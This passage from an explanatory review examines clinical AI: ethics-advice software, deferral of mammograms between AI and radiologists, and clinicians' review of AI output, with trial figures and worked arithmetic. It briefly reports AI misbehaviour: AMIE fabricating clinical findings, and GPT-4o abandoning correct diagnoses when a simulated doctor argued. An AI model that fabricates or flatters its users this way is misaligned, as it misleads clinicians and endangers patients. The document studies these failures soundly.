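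METHAD's most serious mistake concerned patients who were capable of deciding and refused life-saving treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood. Its scores in favour of treating them were 0.3 to 0.6 too high. In most of the training cases, patients had wanted the treatments that would help them most, so there were hardly any examples of autonomy outweighing a large medical benefit. The team reduced the error by adding versions of the cases in which autonomy decided the outcome.

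Most ethicists think doctors must respect a competent adult's refusal of treatment even if the patient will die. METHAD treated the refusal as one consideration among several, so a large enough benefit could outweigh it. A hard limit that blocked any advice to override such a refusal would protect the patient more reliably than extra training cases, as long as the developers had worked out the exceptions.

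### Principles written for LLMs

Developers can also write ethical principles for an LLM in ordinary language. They can include the principles in the prompt, or have a model choose which of two answers fits the principles better and then train the LLM on those choices, much as they would with clinicians' preferences. With either method, the LLM can still violate a principle.

An LLM can discuss principles well and still apply them badly. *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* (Meier, 2026) compares ChatGPT with METHAD, which Meier helped create. It discusses a 2023 test in which other researchers gave ChatGPT, running GPT-4, the case of a woman in labour who refuses a caesarean that doctors think she and the baby need. ChatGPT wrote a paragraph on each of the four principles, but its answer implied that overriding her refusal to protect her own health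 was ethically the same as doing so to protect the baby. Meier argues that only protecting the baby could outweigh her refusal, and even that is open to dispute.

This was one case and a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times, so we can't conclude much from it about current LLMs. A lasting difference is that a user can inspect METHAD's weights, while an LLM's explanation may not reflect how it arrived at its answer. Meier thinks both kinds of tool could help with teaching, but that humans should make the real decisions for now.

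There is little other evidence. *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, a systematic review, found 44 publications, only one of which drew on empirical research. Most of them discuss METHAD or the Patient Preference Predictor, a proposed tool for estimating what patients would choose when they can no longer say. The choice of ethical theory is also in dispute. *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements* (Coin and Dubljević, 2022) compares METHAD with a rival framework, the ADC model.

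### Six proposals for medical agents

An autonomous LLM-based agent would face ethical dilemmas with no ethics committee to consult. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent in charge of the care of a 67-year-old man with advanced pancreatic cancer. Two lines of treatment have failed, and he wants to continue aggressive treatment regardless of the odds. Recommending palliative care would override his wishes, but giving him the drugs may hasten his death.

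They propose six safeguards:

- an ethical reasoning module, which reviews the agent's decisions, discusses them with the agent and keeps a record that others can audit
- conditions under which a human must step in, such as before an irreversible treatment
- a preference profile for each patient, made up of advance directives, surveys of values and optional questions about ethical outlook, which the agent keeps up to date
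- tools and training to help hospital ethics committees review what agents do
- a worldwide public collection of ethical cases for testing agents
- trial deployments for a limited time under a regulator's supervision

The paper proposes all six but reports no tests of them. The reasoning module resembles the second LLM that some developers use to check the first, and it can make the same mistakes as the agent.

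The preference profile is the most interesting idea because it would let the values differ between patients. But knowing what a patient wants doesn't settle how much it should count. The man with pancreatic cancer has stated his wishes clearly, and the agent still has to weigh them against the harm the drugs would do. Profiles can also go out of date. Meier and colleagues point out that advance directives are often vague or don't fit the situation that arises, so METHAD assesses how well a directive applies before giving it weight.

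### Whose values go in

*The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* objects to relying on design to make medical AI ethical. Doctors normally judge how to balance missed cases against false alarms, and whether something in a patient's life should change the treatment. If these questions seem already settled in the software, doctors may think they no longer need to ask them. The designers would then have made decisions that belonged to the doctor and the patient.

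Clinicians and patients often disagree about values. Meier and colleagues cite evidence that people without a disability tend to underrate the quality of life of people who have one. If a doctor enters such an underestimate into a program like METHAD, the advice may go against a treatment the patient would want. A single risk threshold can also conflict with a patient's values. Of two men with a 12% risk of prostate cancer, one might want a biopsy at any risk above 5% and the other only above 20%, so a fixed threshold will be wrong for one of them.

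Supporters of participatory design reply that somebody's values will go into the software anyway, as they did when the manufacturer chose to predict cost. It is better for patients and clinicians to help make such choices openly and early, as in the design loop that AMIA describes. Placing ethicists in development teams can also help, because they may recognise a value judgement that engineers take for a technical detail. An ethicist could have asked why software meant to find sick people predicted their costs instead, but might have accepted the answer that this was standard in the industry. It took outside researchers with access to patients' health records to measure the harm.

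Small companies often can't afford an ethicist. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* (Nemteanu, Mancebo and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of checklists for them, called SAFE-AI, which includes ethicists' knowledge so that ethicists needn't join the daily work. A team works through the checklists as it plans, assesses, builds and monitors a product, and again after any change such as retraining. The framework took 20 weeks to design, with advice from clinicians and regulatory specialists, though the paper's summary doesn't list patients among those consulted. A checklist can remind a team to compare detection rates between groups, but it may not help with a problem that its designers didn't foresee. The designers have not yet run a pilot, so there is no evidence that the framework leads to safer or fairer products.

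Participation can make the choice of values more legitimate, but it can't make people agree. If a panel of patients settles on a 10% threshold for biopsies, it still overrules the man who would have chosen 20%. When there is time, the software can report the risk and let him decide. METHAD similarly lets patients use a slider to show how they weigh a longer life against a better one. With a sepsis alert, there is no time to consult a patient who may be barely conscious, so the hospital has to choose one threshold for everybody. It can at least publish how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed case.

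## How the system decides which cases a clinician sees

A risk threshold can also determine whether a clinician looks at a case. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in breast screening interpret hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. A programme short of radiologists therefore has good reason to let software handle the easy scans. Deferral is a learned or calculated choice of which cases go to a clinician and which the AI handles. It depends on an estimate of whether the clinician or the AI is more likely to make a harmful mistake, whereas Utah's prescription system hands cases over largely because written rules require it.

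### The deferral rule

A case should go to the clinician when the expected harm of the AI's error exceeds the expected harm of the clinician's error plus the cost of the clinician's time:

$$H_{\text{AI}}(x) > H_{\text{C}}(x) + c$$

- $x$ is what the system knows about the case, which may be nothing more than the AI's score.
- $H_{\text{AI}}(x)$ is the expected harm if the AI decides such a case alone. To get it, multiply the probability of each kind of error by the harm that error does, and add the results.
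- $H_{\text{C}}(x)$ is the same sum for the clinician.
- $c$ is the cost of the clinician's time, in the same units as the harms.

Suppose a screening programme counts a missed cancer as 1,000 units of harm, a needless recall (calling a healthy woman back for more tests) as 10, and each reading by a radiologist as 1. The radiologist misses 20% of cancers and recalls 3% of healthy women.

| Risk of cancer | AI would | Harm if AI decides | Harm if radiologist decides, plus her time | Better choice |
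|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | clear | 1.0 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | AI |
| 0.5% | clear | 5.0 | 1.3 + 1 = 2.3 | Radiologist |
| 60% | recall | 4.0 | 120.1 + 1 = 121.1 | AI |

In the last row, the AI does better than the radiologist because a recall at 60% risk is rarely a serious mistake, while a radiologist who dismisses the scan may miss a cancer. She would probably miss fewer than 20% of cancers this obvious, but the AI would still do better even if she missed only 5%. With these numbers, she should read scans with a risk between about 0.16% and 4%.

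How much weight the programme gives to a clinician's time affects which scans she reads. If a staff shortage leads the programme to count each reading as 2 units, the lower risk limit for a reading rises to 0.29%. A clinician then no longer reads the scan of a woman with a 0.2% risk, although her scan has not changed.

### A fixed cut-off or a learned rule

The simplest way to defer is a fixed confidence cut-off, such as sending the radiologist every scan that the AI scores between 0.2 and 0.8. Staff can easily understand and check this rule, but it doesn't account for how well the clinician does on the same scans. If the AI is wrong on 30% of scans scored near 0.5 and the radiologist is wrong on 35% of them, sending her those scans uses her time and adds errors. If the AI is wrong on 10% of scans scored near 0.9 and she is wrong on only 2%, the rule still leaves those scans to the AI, even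 though she would make fewer errors.

A learned rule uses both parties' past errors. CoDoC, which researchers at Google and DeepMind published in 2023, was an early example for medical images. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*, the preprint of that work, describe how it works:

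1. The developers take an existing diagnostic AI and leave it unchanged. It gives each of a set of past cases a confidence score.
2. For the same cases, they collect the clinician's decision and the truth, such as a biopsy result. CoDoC never needs the images.
3. At each score, CoDoC estimates how often the clinician would correct the AI and how often she would introduce a new error.
4. It smooths these estimates, because a few hundred cases contain too few cancers to give a steady picture.
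5. It marks the range of scores where the clinician has the advantage.
6. For a new patient, the AI decides alone if the score is outside that range. Otherwise, the clinician reads the scan in the usual way, without the AI.

CoDoC's objective is a weighted sum of sensitivity and specificity, with weight $\lambda$ on the first and $1-\lambda$ on the second. For a score $z$ that the AI would call clear, deferring changes that sum by

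$$A(z)=\lambda\,f(z,\,C=1\mid D=1)-(1-\lambda)\,f(z,\,C=1\mid D=0)$$

Here $D=1$ means that the patient has the disease, $C=1$ means that the clinician thinks the patient has it, and $f$ measures how common each combination is. The first term represents sick patients whom the AI would miss and the clinician would catch. The second represents healthy patients whom the clinician would recall by mistake. CoDoC defers when $A(z)$ is positive. $\lambda$ accounts for the harms in the general rule, and developers can add a penalty for deferring too often in place of $c$.

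The smoothing in step 4 helps when data is scarce. An older method tries many pairs of cut-offs on past cases and keeps the best pair, but in a small set many pairs do equally well, with no good way to choose between them. CoDoC and the older method gave nearly identical results on large datasets, but CoDoC did better on a US dataset with only 26 cancers available for tuning.

The main test used past mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed within 39 months:

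| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

Deferral to double reading cut readings per scan from 2.1 to 0.7. The preprint's summary gives the reduction in false positives as 25%, but the specificities in the table imply about 21%. The setting that found more cancers raised false alarms from 39 to 49 per 1,000 healthy women. The team treated this as no worse because its test allowed specificity to drop by up to five percentage points.

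Results for tuberculosis were mixed. On chest X-rays from Dhaka, Bangladesh, CoDoC reduced false positives for three of five commercial AI systems but brought no improvement for the two strongest. Even when the team trained the rule directly on the test cases and allowed up to ten separate deferral ranges, it gained almost nothing. Using confidence scores to decide when to defer helps only if the clinician does better than the AI at some scores. The figures also cover only tuberculosis, so they leave out other lung diseases that a radiologist might notice and the AI wasn't built to detect.

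Google funded the study and employed most of its authors. Their announcement, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023), describes the work as "purely theoretical" because it replayed old decisions and no clinic used the system. The study is decent evidence that a learned rule can divide up past cases well, but it can't show how radiologists would behave once the AI had taken the rest of their work.

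### The scans nobody reads

Suppose a programme has 10,000 scans, including 60 with cancer. The AI clears the 6,000 with the lowest risk, and 0.1% of those contain a cancer. Radiologists read the other 4,000 and find 80% of the cancers there.

| | Scans | Cancers | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared by the AI | 6,000 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Read by radiologists | 4,000 | 54 | 43 | 11 |
| If radiologists had read everything | 10,000 | 60 | 48 | 12 |

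A miss rate of 0.1% means that six women have a cancer on a scan that no person looked at. The programme finds five fewer cancers in total and saves 60% of its readings. To find as many as before, the radiologists would have to catch 48 (89%) of the 54 cancers in the scans they still read. They might manage that if they spent the saved time on harder scans, but a manager could instead use the saving to employ fewer radiologists.

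### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in southwest Sweden tested a more cautious arrangement, in which radiologists still read every scan. European programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or AI-supported screening, in which the AI helped decide whether a scan needed one reader or two.

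*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which software, Transpara version 1.7.0, gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read scans scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans scored 8 or higher. If it failed to analyse a scan, the woman got ordinary double reading.

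The final results appeared in the Lancet in 2026, in a paper by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Its main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening did not detect and which doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Together, the two papers report:

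| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no change in false positives. In a randomised trial of this size, these results are strong evidence that most scans don't need a second human reader when the first uses this software.

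The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse on this measure. It narrowly met that standard, because the data is compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

Sensitivity rose significantly, but it counts only interval cancers as missed, so any extra cancer found at screening raises it. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, while the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the rest would have been found at the next screening, so those women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused illness, in which case treatment was unnecessary. Encouragingly, Hernström and colleagues found mostly small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and no increase in the lowest-grade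 cancers confined to the milk ducts. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in grade I, the least aggressive grade. Results from later screening rounds should help show how many of the extra cancers would never have caused illness.

The trial also can't separate the effects of the AI's two jobs, marking images and allocating readers. The extra cancers detected may be due more to the marks than to the allocation, in which case a programme that copied only the allocation would gain less. The trial also took place in a single programme, with one brand of software and mostly experienced radiologists, and Swedish radiologists recall relatively few women.

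MASAI supports using one reader instead of two for most women, but it did not test removing the reader altogether. It also provides some evidence against letting the AI decide alone on the highest-risk scans. The software flagged 655 scans as extra-high risk, and radiologists were supposed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9%. An AI with the final say would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110 that radiologists made in the trial's AI-supported group.

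### Where deferral fails

Deferral does not protect against confident errors. If the AI gives a cancer a very low score, the scan never reaches a radiologist. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, a study of past Norwegian scans, compared two versions of a commercial model. The newer one gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers. Some interval cancers are not yet visible at screening, so a lower score isn't always a mistake. Still, the model was much better at flagging cancers that radiologists had found than those they had missed, and deferral works best when the model and radiologists make different mistakes.

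An update can also make an existing cut-off unreliable. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, so the same score means something different in the two versions. A programme that installs the new version but keeps its old cut-off may clear a different set of women, with a miss rate nobody has checked.

A change in patients has a similar effect. If the programme in the example starts screening women in whom cancer is twice as common at any given score, the 6,000 cleared scans will include 12 missed cancers instead of 6. Dvijotham and colleagues tested one AI model on patients from a US centre whose data had not been used to train it, and the model's accuracy fell. After they tuned CoDoC on 8,783 local scans, it beat both the AI and the centre's radiologists, with 55% fewer readings. A learned rule can therefore adapt, but someone has to collect the local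 data first. The English study needed 39 months of follow-up to establish which women had cancer, and by then a clinic may have new scanners and different patients.

Deferral also leaves a gap in this data because no human labels the scans that the AI clears, much like the thyroid nodules that nobody biopsied. If radiologists checked a random 600 of the 6,000 cleared scans, they would more likely than not find none of the six cancers. Cancer registries would eventually reveal most of them, after the women had developed symptoms or come back for another screening.

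The last problem is the radiologists' workload. In the example, cancers make up 0.6% of all scans but 1.35% of the scans that radiologists read, and the system has removed the easy scans. If an easy scan takes 30 seconds to read and a hard one takes 90, removing 60% of the scans saves only a third of the time, from 150 hours to 100. A hospital that cut its radiologists by 60% would leave the rest with far too much to read.

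The rule also depends on the clinician's error rate on hard scans staying the same when she reads nothing else. Fatigue could raise it, while knowing that cancer is more common among these scans could make her more alert. MASAI's designers showed radiologists the risk scores in the hope of making them more alert. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the gain in detection grew during the trial because radiologists learned to work with the software, so an error rate measured before deployment may soon be out of date. But MASAI's radiologists still read all the easy scans, so the trial can't show how their error rate would change without them.

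## What clinicians catch and miss when they review AI output

Clinicians who review AI output can improve it by correcting errors or make it worse by overruling correct outputs. When the AI is rarely wrong, the damage from overruling can outweigh the benefit of the corrections, but people who call review a safeguard usually think only of the corrections.

### Errors corrected and errors added

The error rate after review, $E$, is:

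$$E=e(1-c)+(1-e)f$$

- $e$ is the share of AI outputs that are wrong.
- $c$ is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. If she rejects a wrong diagnosis and puts another wrong one in its place, she hasn't corrected it.
- $f$ is the share of correct outputs that she spoils.

The first term counts the AI's errors that get past her, and the second counts the errors she adds. Suppose she corrects 60% of the AI's errors and spoils 2% of its correct outputs. For every 1,000 outputs, that works out roughly like this:

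| AI's error rate | AI's errors | Corrected | Added by the reviewer | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 19 | 39 (3.9%) |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 20 | 24 (2.4%) |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both rows, but she makes the worse AI safer and more than doubles the error rate of the better one. This is because the better AI gives her fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to wrongly change.

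Review breaks even when she corrects as many errors as she adds, so that $ec=(1-e)f$. This gives $e=f/(c+f)$, or about 3.2% in the example. For review to reduce errors, she has to correct wrong outputs at more than $(1-e)/e$ times the rate at which she spoils right ones. That factor is 19 if the AI is wrong 5% of the time and 99 if it is wrong 1% of the time. She corrects wrong outputs at 30 times the rate at which she spoils right ones, so her review reduces errors in the first case and adds them in the second.

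The JAMA essay on autonomous AI warns that human corrections will eventually make results worse. This arithmetic supports that warning only if $c$ and $f$ stay the same as the AI improves. A reviewer who learns that the software is usually right may overrule it less often, which would lower both.

The formula also counts every error equally, but errors often differ in how much harm they do. A doctor who cuts a useful sentence from a drafted reply makes it slightly worse, while one who deletes propranolol for a patient with asthma may prevent an emergency. If the errors a doctor corrects are ten times as harmful as the ones she adds, the break-even point falls from 3.2% to about 0.3%, and reviewing an AI that is wrong 1% of the time becomes worthwhile.

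Few studies measure $f$, but Utah's prescription pilot gives a hint. Physicians objected to 65 of every 720 renewals that the AI proposed, and a second physician apparently thought about 43 of those objections were needless. If the second physician was right, the first had needlessly objected to about 6% of the AI's good proposals. Those objections delayed renewals but did not lead to a wrong drug.

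### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Researchers usually measure $c$ by planting errors and seeing how doctors respond. In the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) did this with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, for a total of 264 diagnoses, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians were offered recommendations without errors, while the other half were offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

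Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice that included errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group.

These averages understate the effect of a bad recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the flawed set were sound. If physicians did as well on the sound half as the other group did, they chose the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with a planted error, and the bad advice led them away from the right answer in roughly 29 of every 100 such cases. The effect on doctors who read the advice is probably larger, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

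All the physicians in the trial had the training and access to AI advice, so the trial can't show how much the training helped or whether they would have done better without AI. It does show that 20 hours of training didn't fully protect them from errors in the advice. The model's age matters less here than in most studies because the team planted the errors itself. A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also planted errors in three of six cases, using advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and found that physicians did better when a warning light rated each recommendation.

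Experience seems to help. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI, and 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set were wrong. The last column below applies the formula to their results, with $e$ at 30%:

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong | Error rate after review |
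|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | about 80% | about 20% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | about 81% | about 25% | 36% |
| Very experienced | about 82% | about 46% | 29% |

Twelve of the suggestions (30%) were wrong. Only the very experienced radiologists had a lower error rate than that, and only slightly. The other two groups would have made fewer errors if they had accepted every suggestion.

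The second column matters as much as the third. All three groups went against about 20% of correct suggestions ($f$). Some of this must reflect ordinary disagreement, since radiologists often differ over neighbouring grades, and grading a scan one step too high does not mean missing a cancer.

Every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many of the 12 scans the radiologists would have graded correctly without one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, classes findings from single or simulated studies like this one as signals that need further testing. That seems right, because the gap between 80% and 20% is too large to dismiss but its size in a working clinic is unknown.

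Medical knowledge may not help doctors much in noticing that a system's predictions aren't coming true. DHInsights reports experiments in which doctors were no better than lay people at spotting an AI's classification errors. In one, doctors could see which patients had recovered but didn't notice that patients recovered just as often without a treatment as with it. The researchers attribute this partly to the common tendency to see cause and effect where there is none.

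### Drafted replies to patients

PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-written drafts, which they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors.

According to epocrates, between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, and some sent faulty drafts without any edits. If that range applies to each of the four errors, physicians sent between 52 and 60 of the 80 faulty drafts with the error still in them. Their $c$ was then 25% to 35%, compared with 60% in the first example.

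How much this matters depends on how bad the drafts are. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of drafted replies. In one, cancer specialists reviewed GPT-4's answers to 100 invented patient messages and thought that about 7% of the drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death. If reviewers caught only 30% of such drafts, about 5 in every 100 replies would still be dangerous. This estimate is rough because it combines two very different studies, but it shows why a low $c$ is worrying even when most drafts are fine.

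Pilots in working clinics are less alarming, because clinicians there discard most drafts. In the live studies that Hu and colleagues review, clinicians used 12% of 21,323 drafts in one health system and an average of 20% in another. In a third system, they used 17.5% and sent only 2.6% with little or no editing. Another study found that physicians with drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. They kept the drafts' pleasantries but rewrote much of the substance. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also reports that clinicians in live pilots nearly always had to edit the drafts.

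These figures count against the idea that doctors will send whatever the software writes, and a dangerous draft harms nobody if the doctor ignores it. But the figures don't show that doctors can tell good drafts from bad, because the pilots mainly measured use, time and satisfaction. A clinician who uses one draft in five may be choosing the safest ones or just those that sound most like her. As the drafts improve, clinicians will presumably use more of them, so their ability to spot the remaining errors will matter more than it did in these pilots.

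### What cardiologists caught

The best evidence that doctors can use an LLM without adopting its mistakes comes from a randomised trial of AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google has since replaced, using the records of 107 consecutive patients referred to a Stanford clinic for inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each patient, one with AMIE's written assessment and a chat window, the other without AMIE. A specialist in these diseases then compared the two cardiologists' assessments without knowing which one had been written with AMIE's help.

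| | With AMIE | Without AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist preferred this assessment | 50 patients (46.7%) | 35 patients (32.7%) |
| Clinically significant error | 14 (13.1%) | 26 (24.3%) |
| Important content missing | 19 (17.8%) | 40 (37.4%) |

These are large differences for a trial of this size, and blinding kept the cardiologists' enthusiasm from biasing them. AMIE prevented more errors than it caused. The specialists' comments suggest that much of the benefit came from more complete assessments. Missed diagnoses and wrong tests were about equally common in both groups, and some of the assisted assessments contained too much detail or went beyond the evidence.

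The cardiologists also reported that AMIE had made something up in 7 of the 107 cases, in a way that was probably clinically significant. O'Sullivan and colleagues are reassured that a cardiologist was supervising, and write that fabrications are "most often identified". The trial can't support this, because it counted only the fabrications that cardiologists reported. Those 7 could be all the serious fabrications AMIE produced, or only 35% of them if it produced 20. Somebody would have to check all of AMIE's output against the records to find out how many the cardiologists missed.

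The reported cases show what kind of error a cardiologist can catch. AMIE once described excess ridges of muscle in a patient's left ventricle that the scan report didn't mention, and a cardiologist who knew the report could tell that they weren't there. In another case, two tests gave different figures for how strongly the heart was pumping. AMIE, which didn't have the test dates, concluded that one figure must be wrong. A cardiologist checked the chart and found that both were right, because the patient had received treatment between the tests.

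O'Sullivan and colleagues also found it reassuring that AMIE withdrew its mistakes when cardiologists questioned them, but it may have done so only because they objected. Lopez and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave up right diagnoses almost as readily as wrong ones when a simulated doctor argued with it. Nobody in the AMIE trial systematically challenged AMIE's correct statements to see whether it would defend them.

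The cardiologists worked from past records at a single centre and did not meet the patients. Several of the researchers work for Google. The trial also had no group in which AMIE worked alone, so it does not show whether the specialists would have rated AMIE's unedited assessments better or much worse than the cardiologists' edited versions.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real consultations, found no sign that doctors copied the chatbot's output wholesale. It compared the notes of doctors whose patients had first used the chatbot, called PreA, with the notes of doctors whose patients had not. A classification program could hardly tell the two sets apart, and the doctors' diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans didn't differ significantly. But the notes would also look the same if the doctors had barely read the chatbot's output, in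 which case the trial provides little evidence of how well they would catch its errors.

### Does the pair beat the better partner?

A fair test of review compares the AI alone, the clinician alone, and the two together, as Fraser (2026) argues in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*. The AMIE trial had no group with the AI alone, so it can't show whether the human added anything. The Qazi trial had no group with doctors alone, so it can't show whether the AI added anything.

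*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the results as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average scores divided by the usual spread of scores. On average, the human-AI pairs did better than humans alone ($g=0.64$) but worse than whichever partner was better alone ($g=-0.23$).

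The average combines two opposite results. When the human was better than the AI, the pair did better than either alone ($g=0.46$). When the AI was better, the pair did much worse than the AI alone ($g=-0.54$), although still much better than the human alone. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

Two tasks from one set of experiments show this. In the first, an AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people working alone reached 55%, and people working with the AI reached 69%. In the second, an AI identified birds, also with 73% accuracy, while people reached 81% alone and 90% with the AI. To cut the error rate from 27% to 10% with the birds, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. With the hotel reviews, they added more errors than they removed.

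The formula helps to explain why. Suppose an AI is wrong on 10% of cases, a clinician working alone is wrong on 20%, and their mistakes are independent. If she ignores the AI, she corrects 80% of its errors but makes 20% of its correct outputs wrong, so the error rate is 20%. The rate is 10% if she accepts every output, and 15% if she flips a coin to choose between the AI's answer and her own. To get below 10%, she must correct wrong outputs at more than nine times the rate at which she makes correct ones wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI, which fits the hotel review results.

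Most of this evidence comes from outside medicine. Some experiments used doctors, but others used students or people recruited online, and the AI systems predate today's LLMs. The comparison is also slightly biased against the human-AI pair, because choosing the better partner after seeing both scores favours whichever one was lucky, especially in small experiments.

Still, a later analysis of 52 clinical studies reached much the same conclusion. Hindustan Times reports that clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but that fewer than half of the teams did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. According to Medical Economics, the teams did no better overall than the AI alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, reports that most found benefits from teamwork. This is compatible with the 52-study analysis, because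 a team can do better than the clinician alone without doing better than the AI alone.

Recent comparisons for AI working alone look even worse for the reviewer:

| Test | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Clinicians alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: reasoning score on six written cases | 92% | 76% | 74% |
| MIRA: diagnostic accuracy in 311 simulated cases | 87.8% | – | 78.1% |
| o3: right diagnosis ranked first in complex cases | 60% of 377 | – | 15.9% of a subset |
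| AMIE: appropriate treatment in 159 simulated encounters | 90% | – | 37% |

The first row, from a 2024 trial, is the only one with all three figures. The physicians in that trial gained almost nothing from having GPT-4 available, whereas those in Pakistan accepted too much of ChatGPT's advice. One likely reason for the difference is that the physicians in the 2024 trial had to question the chatbot themselves, while those in Pakistan received finished recommendations. O'Sullivan and colleagues also cite a 2025 trial in which GPT-4 improved physicians' overall performance on patient-management tasks by 6.5%, so the 2024 result may not hold for other tasks.

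MIRA, an autonomous system that works through simulated health records, appeared in Nature in 2026. The last two rows come from the JAMA essay summarised in epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). According to the essay, reviewers' distrust is to blame as well as their credulity. About three-quarters of studies on algorithmic advice found that people resist it, and highly trained experts resist it most. In the formula, credulity lowers $c$ and distrust raises $f$, and the same doctor can be too credulous one day and too distrustful another.

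The essay's case is weaker than its figures make it appear. Physicians attempted only a subset of o3's 377 cases, so the 60% and 15.9% results can't be compared directly. The authors set aside an analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. But newer models have replaced GPT-4 and o3 as well, so the same objection would rule out some of the authors' own evidence. Two of the four authors also have a financial stake in autonomous care. The authors make an exception for radiology, where they accept that AI alone hasn't reliably beaten doctors and that doctors and AI do best together.

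Clinicians can still add useful information to a stronger AI's diagnoses. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which found that people and LLMs make different mistakes and that combining their diagnoses gave the most accurate results. A doctor whose mistakes differ from the AI's has useful information even if she makes more of them. Ordinary review can waste that information because she sees the AI's answer before forming her own.

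### What planted errors and written cases leave out

Researchers plant errors far more often than a usable product should make them. In the Qazi trial, half of the recommendations in the flawed set were wrong. Errors appeared in 30% of the suggestions in the mammogram experiment and 22% of the drafts in the message simulation. The headline results depend on these error rates. With errors in half the cases, bad advice reduced the number of correct diagnoses by the physicians in Pakistan by about 14 per 100 cases. The reduction would be about 0.6 per 100 if only 2% of cases contained errors, assuming the physicians reacted to each error in the same way.

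The rates measured in these experiments might not hold in practice. A doctor who sees a wrong recommendation in every second case has reason to become suspicious and check the rest, so she may catch more errors in an experiment than she would with software that has been right for months. Suspicion can also lead her to reject good advice. If so, both $c$, the share of wrong recommendations she catches, and $f$, the share of correct ones she rejects, would be lower in practice than in the experiment, and it isn't clear whether the final error rate would be higher or lower.

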